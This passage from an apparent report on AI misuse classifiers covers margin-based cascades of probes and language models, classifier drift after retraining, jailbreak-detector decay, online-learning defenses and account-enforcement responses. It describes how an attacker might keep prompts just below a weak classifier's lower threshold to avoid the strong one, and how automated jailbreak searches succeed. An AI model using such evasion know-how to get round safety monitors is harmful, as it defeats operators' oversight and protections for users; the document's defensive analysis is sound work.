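Kramár and colleagues at Google use a margin around the probe's threshold, t, to select requests for a second check. In the simplest design they describe, the probe's score alone determines the outcome when it is far from t. If the score lies between t − δ and t + δ, a language model reads the request and decides. Increasing δ sends more requests to the language model. A more flexible version sets the upper and lower limits separately.

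One such combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Passing 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, but past some point, passing on more cases made the results worse. The uncertainty ranges mostly overlap, so the evidence for the cost saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. The work informed the probes that Google later added to the public versions of Gemini.

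Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker can get the weak classifier in these designs to confidently rate a prompt as harmless, the prompt will never reach the strong one. A search against such a system may therefore cluster around the lower threshold, where prompts are sent to the strong classifier, and stay well below the threshold for refusal, so the operator would have to watch for scores near both.

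### Why the margin moves

Retraining a classifier changes its scores, so a margin that suited the old version may not suit the new one. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifiers at least twice in the summer of 2026. The first change targeted a technique that Amazon researchers had reported. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. A student who asked the same questions in both months might have had many flags in July and almost none in August.

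Because an alarm requires several hits, a small increase in how often harmless queries land in the margin can multiply false alarms. In the earlier example, that rate was 2%, and a rule of four hits in 20 queries wrongly flagged 0.06% of accounts. If retraining raises the rate to 4%, the same rule wrongly flags 0.74%, more than twelve times as many.

A monitor that examines the order of scores can also raise a false alarm when the service retrains its classifier. Suppose a harmless group of 30 similar images has random scores, and the retraining happens after the fifteenth. If the new version scores such images higher by twice their usual spread, the earlier scores will tend to fall below the group's average and the later ones above it. The correlation between neighbouring scores would be about 0.45, and the Ljung–Box test with one lag would give a p-value of about 0.01, so Lee and colleagues'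 detector would flag the group. The operator could avoid this by rescoring the old images with the new classifier, but only if it has kept them.

Harmless use can also change. When a violent film comes out, many stills from it may score just below the threshold within a day, even though the classifier has not changed.

Attacks change fairly slowly. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Its confidence also fell gradually on the jailbreaks that were hardest for it to detect, so old kinds of attack may drift down into the near-threshold band without anybody searching for it.

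The researchers then retrained the detector every week, using its own decisions as labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with correct human labels gave the same result.

Retraining the detector only on the inputs it was least certain about worked badly. With the false positive rate fixed at 1%, a detector retrained weekly on everything caught 99.8% of jailbreaks. One retrained on the most uncertain half caught 97.8%, slightly fewer than one that was never retrained. The detector probably mislabels near-threshold examples most often, so training on them alone reinforces its mistakes.

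The method also fails when an attack is new. The retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful answers in two kinds of automated attack that were missing from the data. A separate monitor, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also draws other harmful answers, caught 51% and 79%. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, which is too many for automatic blocking on most services but perhaps acceptable for finding cases to show an analyst.

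Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers were not adapting to the detector. For many of the jailbreaks, they estimated the dates of use from votes on a website that collected them. Someone actively searching for a gap could move much faster than this.

### What to do when the alarm goes off

If only 9% of alarms are right, suspending every flagged account would punish more than ten innocent people for each attacker. That is justified only if stopping one attacker is worth more than ten wrongful suspensions, which might be true when the attacker is after help with biological weapons, but hardly when the attacker is after violent pictures. Responses milder than suspension can be justified even when the system is less certain that an account belongs to an attacker.

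The mildest response to a warning is closer review. A stronger classifier or a person looks at the account's recent queries while the service answers as before. If answers arrive at the usual speed, neither an attacker nor an innocent user will notice the review, though an innocent user may lose some privacy if a person reads the conversation. Review cannot stop a search until it leads to some further action, so it has to be quick.

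Rate limits slow a search down. If an account may send 100 queries a day, a search of 20,000 queries takes 200 days, and most people would never reach the limit. An attacker with 200 accounts can finish in a day, so the limit has to cover a whole group of related queries. If the limit starts only after a suspicious query, the attacker learns that something set off an alarm, which a limit on everyone would not reveal. A limit triggered this way also slows down honest security testers at the busiest point in their work.

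The service can also repeat an earlier answer, as Wang and colleagues suggest. A repeated answer looks like an ordinary one, so it doesn't reveal the detection as a ban or refusal would. This works less well if the service shows detailed scores, because identical fifteen-digit scores for two different images would reveal the repetition. It can also mislead an honest user. Someone who crops the violent part out of a blocked photograph and uploads the rest would see it blocked again, with no sign that the service had ignored the change.

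A language model service can hand a suspicious request to a less capable model. Fable 5 does this openly, although Anthropic blocks some requests outright, including those that try to extract the model's reasoning. An attacker learns as much from the switch as from a refusal, but an innocent user still gets an answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on one set of agent tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for those the safeguards diverted, though the diverted tasks may have been harder.

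Hiding such a response would deny the attacker that information, but it would also give honest users worse results with no explanation. Anthropic initially hid its safeguards against the use of Fable 5 for frontier model development. After researchers objected, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and added that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

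A service can also change its defence during the search. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, placed a small model in front of a language model to rewrite each request more plainly. After every five requests, the system updated the small model, treating any request the language model had refused as harmful and making refusals of similar requests more likely. The researchers also damped repeated adjustments in the same direction, because the many similar prompts in a search could otherwise distort the defence.

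Five automated attacks on Llama 3, an open model, succeeded on average 94% of the time with no defence, 55% when the rewriting model was kept fixed, and 32% when it was updated. Another classifier judged whether an attack had succeeded. What an attacker learns from each refusal goes out of date as the boundary moves.

The effect on innocent users is less clear. Kaneko and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts good reference answers better. On harmless questions it was 7.4 with no defence, 6.8 with the fixed rewriting model and 7.0 with updates, so the answers did not get worse on average. Perplexity does not measure how often the system wrongly refused someone, though. The system treats every refusal as evidence of harm, so one mistaken refusal can make others more likely, including for other users. Training again on known harmless examples, as the researchers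 did, should limit this. The updates also require more computation.

Suspension is the most severe response. An attacker learns from it that the account's behaviour gave it away, but loses little if they have other accounts. An innocent user may lose years of work or access to a service their employer depends on. In *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, a customer complains of losing a whole service and suspects the cause was medical students uploading study material with explicit terminology. The customer had expected Microsoft to refuse only the offending request. Nobody has confirmed the cause, but the case illustrates how one person's near-threshold material could affect everyone who shares an account.

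### What the companies disclose

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The January edition reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months. The August 2025 edition reported 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals for the first half of 2025, so the share of successful appeals rose from about 3% to 11% in a year.

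These figures do not give a false positive rate. The reversals amount to 0.4% of the bans in early 2026, but many wrongly banned people may never have appealed. If everyone had appealed and 11% had won, about 1.2 million bans would have been reversed. The true number of mistakes is probably far lower, since operators of fake accounts have little reason to appeal. Anthropic also bans people for reasons unrelated to classifiers, such as opening an account from an unsupported country.

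Repeated violations are one of the grounds for a ban. Anthropic warns developers when harmful use across their account passes certain thresholds, which it does not state. *Clio* adds that Anthropic generally does not remove an account for a single violation involving sexual content, and that it took no automatic action based on topic groups alone. A small team reviewed suspicious groups first.

OpenAI asks developers to attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user, to each request. When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks that identifier completely and "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". After repeated violations, the developer's whole organisation can lose access. OpenAI says identifiers make it less likely that one person's misuse will disrupt everyone else. If OpenAI suspects cyber misuse, it may temporarily revoke one user's access after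 human review and warnings, or the whole organisation's if the developer has not supplied identifiers. Users can report a mistaken block, but OpenAI says this does not immediately remove checks on the account.

Both companies therefore act on an account's history of flags. Neither discloses whether scores below the threshold play any part in these decisions.

Anthropic's storage rules do not make clear whether it keeps the scores of chats that pass, or for how long. It keeps the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and its classification scores for up to seven, but this rule sets no period for the scores of other chats. An older statement, *Data input controls and audit*, gave seven years for classification scores on all products, without limiting this to flagged chats.

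Anthropic uses unflagged conversations in some of its enforcement. *Clio* describes a case in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated the group, found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic also temporarily retains requests to some newer models because its classifiers can detect certain attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, only by examining many requests together. Anthropic does not specify whether those classifiers use the scores from the first screening or only the text.
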